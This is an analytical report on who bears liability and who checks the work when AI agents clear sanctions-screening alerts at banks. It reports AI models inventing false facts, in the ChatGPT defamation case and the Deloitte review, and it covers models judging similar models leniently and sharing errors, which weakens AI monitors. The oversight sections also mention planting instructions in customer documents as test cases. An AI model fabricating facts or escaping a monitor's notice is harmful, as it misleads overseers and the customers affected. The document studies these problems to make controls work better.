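Something very similar happened to Sergio Ramirez in California in 2011. A Nissan dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, and received an alert that his name matched one on OFAC's list. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion had used another company's software to compare only first and last names, although it also had dates of birth.

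Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. His class had 8,185 members who had asked TransUnion for their files in a seven-month period and received notice that they were a potential match. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

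In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the class could not sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. Standing, the right to bring a case there, requires a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent the alerts of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the period, which the Court compared to defamation. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but nobody had shown that TransUnion sent them to anyone. The Court compared those alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. Only Ramirez had standing on two further claims, about the format of TransUnion's letters.

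Under the ruling, a bank's customers usually can't sue in federal court over an agent's false suspicion unless it caused them concrete harm. A frozen payment counts, but an alert that an analyst quietly cleared the next morning probably doesn't. The customer also needs a law to sue under, and IEEPA protects people who act in good faith in reliance on it. A bank that froze a payment by honest mistake would certainly raise that defence.

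Ramirez could sue TransUnion directly because the law regulates companies that supply reports on consumers to others. The law probably doesn't cover software that a bank runs on its own files. Job applicants are testing that limit in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a California case from January 2026, by arguing that an AI vendor's profiles of them are consumer reports. If they win, a compliance vendor whose agent searches the web and assembles a profile of a bank's customer could face similar claims.

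An AI system can also harm someone by inventing a damaging fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the developer in May 2025 after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a radio host. The journalist had realised within about an hour and a half that it was false. If a bank believed a claim its AI agent had invented about a customer and closed the account, the case would be harder for the developer to defend, though the developer could still argue that the bank should have checked.

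### Michigan's automated fraud system

The best-known American case of mass false matches involved MiDAS, a system Michigan introduced in October 2013 to search for fraud in unemployment claims. It could decide cases without human involvement. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so people who had worked for part of the quarter and then lost their jobs appeared to have been working while they collected benefits. MiDAS sent questionnaires, many of them to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

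Michigan stopped the fully automated decisions in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A further review still found errors in 44% of the fraud findings in which a person had taken part.

In *Cahoo v. SAS*, people accused of fraud sued state officials and the companies that helped build the system, including SAS and FAST Enterprises. The constitutional right to a fair procedure applies against the government, so the plaintiffs had to argue that the vendors had in effect acted for the state. The trial court found that argument sufficient at an early stage, and in 2019 a federal appeals court let a due process claim against the officials continue. But in 2023 the appeals court ruled for the remaining defendants, and the case never produced a judgment against a vendor.

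In *Bauserman*, a separate case against the state's unemployment agency, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution. Michigan, which had used the automated system, paid $20 million to settle, just as a bank would pay for its agent's missed matches.

### Can a vendor be the firm's legal agent?

A hiring case currently offers the most promising route to holding a vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and got none of them. Chang reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that some rejections arrived within minutes. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

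American employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's "agent", meaning someone who acts on its behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. By contrast, she reasoned, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out applicants over 40, because the employer would have made the decision.

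Chang proposes a test based on how much of the decision the customer has handed over. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human sees them, but not if it just supplies a database. If the software only recommends, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters really decide or just approve the recommendations. The test corresponds closely to the four degrees of delegation in alert clearing. Under it, a vendor would be more exposed when its AI agent closes alerts alone than when it ranks them, and a human reviewer with 72 seconds per proposal wouldn't protect the vendor much.

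The case is ongoing. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the court let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The judge also refused Workday's March request for an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring this type of age claim at all (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

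On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject further nationwide classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argued that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants reported the same rejections from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone or that it was in fact the employers' agent.

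A victory for Mobley would help a fined bank very little. Mobley's argument depends on the word "agent" in employment statutes, and the sanctions regulations have no similar provision making a vendor liable for a bank's payment. A victory would also add a defendant without releasing the employer, since a principal keeps its own duties when it appoints an agent. Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns that employers may face claims of their own and disputes with Workday over who must indemnify whom.

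It could still help some innocent customers. A court that accepts the reasoning in hiring cases might apply it to other laws that cover agents or people who take part in a decision, such as those against lending discrimination. California's employment rules already include a similar principle. Since October 2025, they have defined an employer's agent to include someone who carries out a function the employer traditionally performed, even through an automated system.

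### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has made it easier to sue the makers of software, but not for the losses a bank is likely to suffer. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

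A developer can be liable if its model is a defective component of the vendor's product. Blycha and colleagues note that courts will judge whether a product is defective partly by its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. A company also remains liable for a defect that its own later update introduces. None of the companies can exclude this liability by contract, so disclaimers like Unit21's would not protect them from a claim under the directive.

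Only natural persons can claim, however, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

A bank can't claim under the directive, because it is a company and a fine is not a kind of damage the directive covers. Abd al-Rahim Haddad is a natural person, but he can't claim much either, because a frozen payment or a lost contract is a purely financial loss, which the directive also doesn't cover. He could claim only if the affair had caused, say, a diagnosed depression. He would probably do better under European data protection law, which allows compensation for the unlawful use of inaccurate personal data, including for distress.

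Data protection law may also apply directly to some vendors. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. The court's reasoning resembles Lin's in the Workday case. It applies more readily to a company that sells risk scores than to one whose software runs under the bank's instructions.

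The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled part of this gap by helping both companies and individuals bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants with purely financial losses therefore still depend on each country's own negligence rules, and proving what happened inside an AI system can be the most expensive part of the case.

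### Insurance

Insurance may not cover what the vendor won't, because insurers are becoming more careful about AI. According to the opinion column in American Banker, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since 1 January 2026, using standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. The clauses are optional, so two banks with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

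General liability insurance would not have paid an OFAC penalty anyway. It mainly covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms, including defamation. The exclusion therefore matters more for false matches, for example if a customer sues because an agent's report called him a terrorist.

A bank would claim for missed matches under its professional liability policy or the policy that protects its directors. These often exclude fines or cover them only where the law allows it, and in Britain the FCA forbids firms to insure themselves against its penalties. The policies may still cover the costs of lawyers and investigations. Some insurers are narrowing these policies too. W. R. Berkley, for instance, has drafted an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

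The vendor's insurance needs the same scrutiny, because a vendor's promise to pay is worth little if it has neither insurance nor savings. A bank can follow the 2023 guidance and require its vendor to carry several million dollars of cover, but the policy may still exclude the product the bank bought. A lawyer can check the exclusions in an hour or two.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has offered cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. A policy for an alert-clearing agent would need an agreed measure of performance, such as the share of true matches the agent misses. A bank or vendor that has never measured this would find it hard to buy cover at a reasonable price.

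## Who checks the work when AI also does the audit?

People and licensed firms still sign audits, and regulators in Britain and the United States hold them responsible whatever software they used. But an audit done with AI may not find the errors of an AI control. A bank's auditors could use AI to recheck every alert that its screening agent cleared, which would take far too long by hand, but if the two systems are similar, they may miss the same people.

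### Operating a control and giving assurance on it

When an agent clears the alert on Abdurrahman Haddad, it operates a control. Assurance means testing whether the control works and reporting the result to someone who relies on it, such as the board, investors or a customer. An auditor who reopens Haddad's file may compare the same names and birth dates as the agent did, but gathers evidence separately and doesn't answer to the people who run the control. A second agent that rechecks clearances for the compliance department is therefore another control, even if its vendor markets it as an auditor.

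Independence matters because people are reluctant to find fault with their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) that auditors can't be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An auditor who helped configure the bank's agent should let someone else audit it for the next year.

Independent auditors can still fail if they rely on the wrong evidence. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its balance sheet turned out not to exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. An AI tool could have read those documents perfectly and reached the same wrong conclusion. An auditor who reviews the alerts an AI agent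 has cleared makes a similar mistake by reading only the agent's written reasons. A better audit would check the agent's decisions against the payment message, the customer's identity documents and a fresh copy of the sanctions list.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is the most likely of the three kinds of assurance discussed here to find a missed match, because it can open any file in the bank. But SR 26-2 doesn't cover AI agents, so it gives internal audit no standard for testing one.

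AI could make internal audit much more effective. A random sample would probably miss all 5 of the example bank's wrong clearances, but an AI checker could reread every alert the agent cleared. If it recognised 95% of the wrong clearances, it would usually find 4 or 5 of them. It would also question correct clearances, about 40,000 of them if it made false matches as often as GPT-4o did in the OpenSanctions test. Reviewing those would take about two people a year, which is affordable for a bank whose agent does the work of nearly 50.

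But the auditors lose much of this advantage if they buy the checker from the agent's vendor or let the team that maintains the agent also maintain the checker, because they then depend on the people they are supposed to be testing.

### External audit

External auditors probably wouldn't find the payment to Haddad. They look for misstatements large enough to matter to investors, and a $1 million penalty wouldn't matter much to those of a large bank. But auditors already use AI for assurance, and their regulators have considered what can go wrong. KPMG uses a tool to scan millions of accounting entries for anomalies, and Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and complex contracts, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025).

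The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, examined how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools. It reports that all six tested their tools before release, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval templates. Firms generally retested a tool when it changed, but often relied on the person in charge of it to notice when a change required a new test. Only one firm also set a maximum time between tests, which was three years.

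These findings don't show that the tools worked badly. They also cover automated tools of all kinds, as the firms described them in 2024. At that time, the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar assistants. But a firm that doesn't measure how a tool affects its audits won't know if the tool makes them worse.

The FRC followed in March 2026 with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it called the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance accepts that firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so testing the model's output may matter more. Firms may need to test a tool again when an update materially changes its performance. They should also set their tolerance for errors according to how much of the tool's output people recheck.

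In one of the FRC's examples, auditors use AI to summarise board minutes but still read the minutes themselves. In another, a tool reads a company's contracts, scores each for the risk of misstated revenue, and selects the riskiest for the auditor to test. Nobody checks each contract's score. If the tool gives a risky contract a low score, the auditor probably never opens it, just as nobody opens an alert that an autonomous agent wrongly cleared. The fictional firm in this example relies on thorough testing before release and tells staff to watch for signs that the tool is missing things.

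The FRC has a reasonable argument for allowing this. A tool that reads every contract may leave less overall risk than a person who reads a few, even if the tool makes more mistakes per contract. The argument depends on knowing how often the tool misses a risky contract, and the 2025 review gives little reason to think firms were measuring this in live audits.

### American standards on supervision and quality control

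The United States has less guidance specific to AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. In November 2025 one of its members, Christina Ho, said the board had fallen behind on technology (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). A month later, the board's acting chair warned that too much reliance on AI could erode auditors' scepticism (CFO Brew, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*, 2025). The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, has since issued a practice aid that advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026).

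Under *AS 1201*, one of the PCAOB's general standards, the partner in charge is responsible for the audit and for supervising the people who work on it. The rules on supervising staff fit an AI agent awkwardly because it isn't a member of the team in the ordinary sense. But the partner is still responsible for the whole engagement, including any part an agent performed.

A new standard, QC 1000, covers the firm's own system of audit quality control. The PCAOB (2025) postponed its effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026. In September the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments to reduce the standard's cost, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission. One amendment would drop a requirement for outside oversight of some firms' quality control.

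Under another amendment, which matters more for shared AI tools, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit would have to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency could have left it without enough evidence or led to a wrong conclusion. This limit is sensible for one employee's slip, but an AI tool may repeat an error in hundreds of audits, and an error that did little harm in the audit where someone noticed it could have done much more in another.

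### Who signs and who gets penalised

| Kind of assurance | Who signs or reports | Who can face a penalty if an AI tool misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit at a bank | The head of internal audit, to the board | Usually the bank, and in serious cases the auditors |
| External audit, Britain | A named partner, for the firm | The firm and the partner |
| External audit, United States | The firm, which names the partner in a public filing | The firm, the partner and other staff |
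| Security report (SOC 2) | An accounting firm | The accounting firm and its accountants |

The tool's vendor usually signs nothing, and audit regulators generally have no direct power over it. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that firms and the partners who sign for them remain accountable for audit quality. An auditor is therefore in a similar position to the bank, but isn't strictly liable. A regulator must show that the audit fell short of professional standards, not just that it missed something.

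Penalties for failures in ordinary audits show who would be at risk if an AI audit failed. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits, barred it for two years from new audits of certain companies, including listed ones, and fined individual auditors. In January 2025, the OCC also penalized two internal auditors, Wells Fargo's former chief auditor and another audit executive, over the bank's fake-accounts scandal.

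### Certification and the Delve allegations

A bank that buys an AI agent often asks the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's security and related controls. The report won't show how many sanctioned people the agent misses, but it may be the only independent evidence the bank has about the vendor. Start-ups now sell software that collects the evidence for these reports. The vendor being audited pays for the software, and giving the opinion is the accounting firm's job, so the software company shouldn't write it.

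In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, one of these start-ups, of almost exactly that. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company faked evidence, skipped major requirements and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. Development Corporate, a consultancy, repeats the claim that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. Audit reports normally share standard wording, so the repetition matters mainly if it extends to the tests and their results.

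Delve denied generating the reports. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Delve also said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network, and offered customers new audits free of charge. In effect, Delve conceded that some of its auditors weren't good enough, but not that it had faked evidence or written their conclusions. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, but that doesn't prove the allegations. The public dispute that spring was between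 an anonymous writer, who relied on documents, and the company, which denied the claims. No court or regulator had tested the documents or the denials.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* describes Delve as an AI-powered compliance start-up. But identical sentences with identical mistakes suggest copied templates, because a language model writing each report from scratch would probably have varied the wording. Even if every allegation is true, the main failure was that the auditors weren't independent, and the same thing could have happened without AI.

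A case in Australia shows more clearly how AI can damage assurance work. In 2025 the government published a review by Deloitte of an automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The Associated Press reported that the review, which cost about A$440,000, cited nonexistent academic work and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

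A university researcher noticed the false references because the report was public and the researcher knew the subject. A bank's internal audit reports are confidential, so someone who could spot an invented fact in one is less likely to read it.

### When one model checks another

Suppose the example bank's agent misses 5% of true matches, and internal audit uses an AI checker that also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of true matches (5% of 5%). With 100 true matches a year, one would go undetected every four years on average. If both fail on the same matches, the checker catches none of the agent's errors, and five matches go undetected every year.

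Most pairs of systems will fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. If each system has a miss rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share of problems that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Correlation between errors | True matches both miss | Undetected over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 |
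| 1 (same items) | 5% | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the number of undetected errors almost five times as large. To measure the correlation, the bank has to run both systems on the same planted cases with known answers and count how many of the agent's misses the checker catches. Testing the checker alone wouldn't reveal the correlation, because the checker misses 5% in every row.

Research suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched at most a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the most accurate models also made similar errors across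 developers. The 60% figure can't go directly into the table because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

A model may also be too lenient when it judges answers like its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, replacing both the agent and the checker with better models would reduce the errors of each, but the two would share a larger proportion of the errors that remained.

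The FRC is more optimistic. It suggests that one language model can review another's work, and that even the same model can provide "meaningful review" if its instructions give it different priorities. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It gave 14 open models identical errors, presented either as the model's own output or as someone else's. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this failure rate by 89%. The models often had the knowledge to find the error but didn't use it, and a separate review can help them use it.

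But a new instruction can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If a model doesn't recognise "Abdurrahman" as a spelling of "Abd al-Rahman", it will probably repeat its screening mistake when it audits. Two different models will also make the same error if both use an outdated sanctions list or a customer file with the wrong birth date. The FRC recommends using different models where appropriate, but for a bank, using different evidence may be at least as important.

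The best second check may be a simple rule rather than another language model. An auditor could take the rule from Huyut's test, which clears a customer only if the birth dates conflict, run it over everything the agent had cleared, and send the disagreements to a person. In that test, it would have caught the listed people whom Qwen cleared despite judging their names and dates correctly. The rule would be much less useful for payments without a birth date, because it would send all of them to a person. For those, the bank might use a model from another developer to choose which ones a person reads first, and give that person more than 72 seconds.

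## How can a firm tell that an AI control has stopped working?

The best way is to regularly plant cases whose right answers the firm knows among those the control handles, and count how many it gets wrong. Reviewing a random sample of past decisions is more common, but it would almost never reveal that the example bank's agent misses 5% of true matches. Planted cases reveal only the kinds of failure someone thought to test for, so a bank also needs other ways to notice a fault, and records good enough to trace the fault to someone.

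### Why random samples find so little

The agent cleared 999,905 alerts in a year and was wrong about 5 of them. Suppose a reviewer reopens 3,000 of the cleared alerts at random, or 0.3%. The sample has a 99.7% chance of missing each wrong clearance, so the chance that it misses all 5 is 0.997⁵, or about 98.5%. The reviewer therefore has about a 1.5% chance of finding even one.

For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to review a share *f* of the alerts such that (1 − *f*)⁵ = 0.05. This gives *f* = 0.45, or about 450,000 files.

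| Cleared alerts reopened | Chance of finding at least one error | Working years, at five minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 41% | 5 |
| 450,000 | 95% | 22 |

The review in the last row would use up almost half the labour that the agent saves. The figures in all four rows hold only if the reviewer recognises an error on opening the file, which automation bias makes doubtful.

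Even a lucky find would mislead the bank. One error in 3,000 files suggests about 333 in the whole year, when there were 5.

Most firms can't learn much from true matches because they rarely see one. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 98% of firms with automated screening had identified no true matches in their payments since 2022. These firms may have had no sanctioned customers or payees, but broken controls would produce the same figure.

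### Planting true matches

A seeded test is a planted case with a known right answer. If the bank plants 300 true matches, an agent that misses 5% of such cases will miss about 15. The count will vary by chance, but from 15 misses the bank could infer that the true miss rate for such cases is probably between 3% and 8%. The chance that this agent would catch all 300 is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in 5 million.

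Seeds work much better than samples because every seed is a true match, while only 1 in 10,000 of the bank's real alerts is.

If the agent misses none of the seeds, the bank still can't conclude that it never misses. If the real miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero misses in 300 tests therefore means, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 1%. It takes about 60 clean tests to rule out a rate of 5%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

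One method in Huyut's experiment escalated every alert, so it could not wrongly clear anybody. It missed none of the 1,117 listed people who reached it, yet the published confidence interval for its miss rate ran up to 0.3%, close to 3/1,117.

By the same rule, finding no errors in a random sample of 3,000 cleared alerts shows only that fewer than 0.1% of the clearances were wrong, which for this bank means fewer than about 1,000. The bank had only 100 true matches, so the control could have missed all of them and the sample could still have come back clean.

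At half a second per alert, the agent would get through 3,000 seeds in 25 minutes, so most of the effort would go into writing good ones.

In July 2022, the FCA began testing firms' automated screening this way, with an invented data set that the firms load into their own systems, according to UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology will impact*. AML Analytics (2026), a vendor of such tests, reports that alerts in the FCA's tests correctly identified the sanctioned party 90% of the time when the name matched exactly and 75% of the time when the spelling differed slightly, though many of the firms had presumably believed that their screening worked.

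### What the seeds must look like

Suppose the agent misses half of the listed people whose names have Turkish spellings but catches everyone else. If such spellings make up a tenth of real true matches, its overall miss rate is 5%. If 30 of the 300 seeds have Turkish spellings, the bank will see about 15 misses. If none do, it will see no misses and conclude from the 3/*n* rule that the rate is below 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result applies only to cases like the seeds, and the second set doesn't resemble the bank's real cases.

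A bank can reduce this problem by dividing the seeds into groups. A reasonable starting point is Huyut's combination of six kinds of name, including aliases, reordered names and typing errors, with two kinds of birth date. The bank could add one-word names, names containing digits and names longer than the system's character limit, which raised no alert at some firms in the FCA's tests, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. For an agent, it could also add customer documents with planted instructions and files that lack a birth date.

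Small groups give imprecise estimates. If an agent catches all twenty seeds in a group, the bank can conclude only that its miss rate there is below about 15%. Twenty seeds are enough to expose an agent that always gets one kind of name wrong, which is the kind of repeated mistake a bank should fear most from an agent, but they won't expose one that gets that kind of name wrong one time in fifty.

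The seeds can be faulty, like the 21 customers with wrong birth dates in Huyut's test. A bank should first check its seeds by running a simple rule with predictable results over them. That takes minutes and would have caught Huyut's mistake.

Seeds will still differ somewhat from real evasion, because people who evade sanctions adapt and nobody has a complete list of their methods. The FCA's *Synthetic data anti money laundering project report* (2026) lists evolving criminal behaviour as one risk of using artificial data. The law firm TLT's commentary, *FCA synthetic data and anti money laundering project report*, concludes that firms must still ground their systems in real-world testing. Real missed matches are the best source of new seeds. When another bank or an examiner finds one, the bank should plant variations of it from then on.

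### Noticing silence and change

A bank needs a signal whose absence raises an alarm, because seeds run in a separate test system can't reveal that the live system is switched off. Every hour, it could send an invented payment to a listed name through the live system, with a block at the end so that no money can move. If no alert appears within ten minutes, an alarm phones someone. The alarm has to come from a separate system, and a named person has to be responsible for answering it. TradeStation's daily alerts stopped for more than eight months without anyone in compliance reacting.

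A bank can also check that it screened as many payments as it sent, and that its copy of the sanctions list has as many entries as the government's. Either check can fail even when the hourly test payment passes. At Metro Bank, the software received most accounts but gave no warning that the rest were missing.

Sanctions lists also change between two steps of the same payment. In one case the FCA describes, a retail bank screened a payment, which then came back shortly after its original sender had become subject to sanctions. The bank didn't screen the returning payment against the new list, so it sent the money back to the sender when it should have frozen it.

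A bank should rerun its seeds after every change to the model, its instructions, the software around it or the data it receives. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) lists working with vendors to retest after list updates or changes in matching logic among the good practices the FCA saw. The best comparison uses the same seeds on the old and new versions. If the miss rate doubled from 4% to 8%, as it did between two Claude models in the OpenSanctions test, the bank would expect about 12 misses from 300 seeds before the change and 24 after. It could then read the dozen or so new misses to see what they had in common.

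A small daily test can catch changes the developer makes without telling the bank. With 20 seeds a day, a collapse in performance would show up the next morning, and a smaller decline would emerge over the three weeks it takes to accumulate 300. The bank should keep some seeds secret from the vendor and replace them regularly, or the product may improve only on the seeds.

### Looking again at what the agent cleared

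Reviewers are much more likely to find errors if they sample the files where errors are likely instead of sampling at random. Suppose that 4 of the 5 wrong clearances are among the riskiest 2% of cleared alerts, about 20,000 files. If reviewers draw their 3,000 files from that group, the chance of finding at least one error rises from 1.5% to 48%. One analyst could read all 20,000 in about a year and would find all 4.

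How well this works depends on how the bank defines "riskiest". The agent's confidence is a poor guide, because an agent that assigns high confidence to Abdurrahman and Abd al-Rahman being different names will rank Haddad's file as low-risk. The bank can better judge risk from signs the agent didn't produce, such as matching birth dates, a high score from the old fuzzy matcher, a large payment, or a clearance soon after an update. It should still draw a small random sample from the other 98%, in case its definition of risk is wrong.

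A second matcher that works differently can check for errors without a person, although two AI systems may make the same errors. It can also find people the first matcher raised no alert for, if it runs on the raw payments and customer records. In Huyut's test, a second search method added 1,560 alerts to the original 5,823 and found 22 more listed people. That is about 71 extra alerts for each person found, which would have been a lot for human analysts to review but isn't for an AI agent.

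The second system should see the evidence but not the first one's argument. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that sort cybersecurity alerts, reports that review within the same line of reasoning made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The paper proposes that one agent reach a conclusion and another challenge it using the same evidence, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Likewise, an agent that checks sanctions clearances could work without seeing the first agent's explanation of why Haddad was not the sanctioned person.

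### Limits, shutdown and fallback

Everything above finds errors after the agent has made them, and usually after the money has gone. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically that detection can't substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. They study the stability of the whole financial system, their figures are illustrative, and their conclusion depends partly on the assumption that review can't intercept the harmful action in time. But that assumption holds for most payments that an agent clears by itself.

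The most direct prevention is to limit which alerts the agent may clear alone. A bank could let it clear an alert only when ordinary software confirms that the birth dates conflict, and send everything else to a person. In Huyut's test, a rule of this kind escalated 18% of the innocent customers who had triggered alerts. At that rate, the example bank would need about nine analysts to read about 180,000 alerts a year, compared with 50 analysts without the agent. The real figure could be much higher, because many payments carry no birth date, and Huyut deliberately gave most of the namesakes in the test conflicting birth dates.

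A bank also has to be able to stop the agent and carry on without it. One retail bank in the FCA's review lost its external screening system and had no effective backup. The bank couldn't block payments as it processed them, and thousands of them entered the queue unscreened.

The example bank's million alerts a year come to about 4,000 each working day. If it has kept ten analysts and each takes five minutes per alert, they can handle 960 a day, and the backlog grows by more than 3,000 a day. The bank would then have too few analysts to fall back on manual review. It could instead return to the previous version of the model, if the vendor still offers it, or use a stricter rule filter and delay the payments that the filter can't settle.

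A control that fails closed stops payments when it breaks, while one that fails open lets them through. Failing closed is safer for sanctions, but it angers customers, so someone will be under pressure to bypass it. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) recommends deciding before an outage how to handle payments manually, including who may approve them, what evidence approvers need and how the bank will later match the payments with its normal records. The bank should also test the manual process by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet morning, which would show whether the off switch works and how fast the queue grows.

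### Records that show who was at fault

Once the bank discovers the payment to Haddad, it has to work out why the agent cleared it. The answer can be worth a lot of money, because it affects OFAC's view of the bank, any claim against the vendor and the position of the manager in charge.

| Record | What it can settle about the payment | Where a fault may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the sanctions list | Whether Haddad was on the copy in use | With the bank or its list supplier, if an update failed |
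| Versions of the model, instructions and software | Whether the errors began with a change | With whoever made the change |
| Inputs | Whether the agent received his birth date | With the bank, if it never connected that data |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent looked up the customer, and whether the lookup worked | With the vendor, if the agent carried on after an error |
| Approvals | Who approved the clearance, what they saw and how long they had | With the reviewer, or the manager who set the pace |
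| Named owner | Who accepted the test results and set the agent's limits | With that manager |

No single row is enough. If the agent had the right birth date and a current list but still cleared Haddad, the model's judgement looks like the cause. Whether the vendor or the bank is at fault may depend on the version record. An error that began the day after an unannounced update points to the vendor or the developer. If the error had been there since the launch and 60 Turkish seeds would have exposed it, that points to the manager who approved the launch without them. The bank should therefore keep its test results with its case files.

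It needs to save the agent's original output too, because it may be unable to reproduce it later.

Supervisors are raising their expectations for these records. According to A-Team Insight, firms that use AI tools for sanctions must be able to show how the tools generate alerts, how the firm governs the data behind them and how it reviews the decisions.

The owner should be a person who can answer a regulator's questions, not a department or a piece of software. Gong and colleagues give each agent a permanent identifier, so that a log shows which agent acted, and link it to a named human owner and to the body that approved the agent's mandate.

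### Why the agent's own reasons don't prove much

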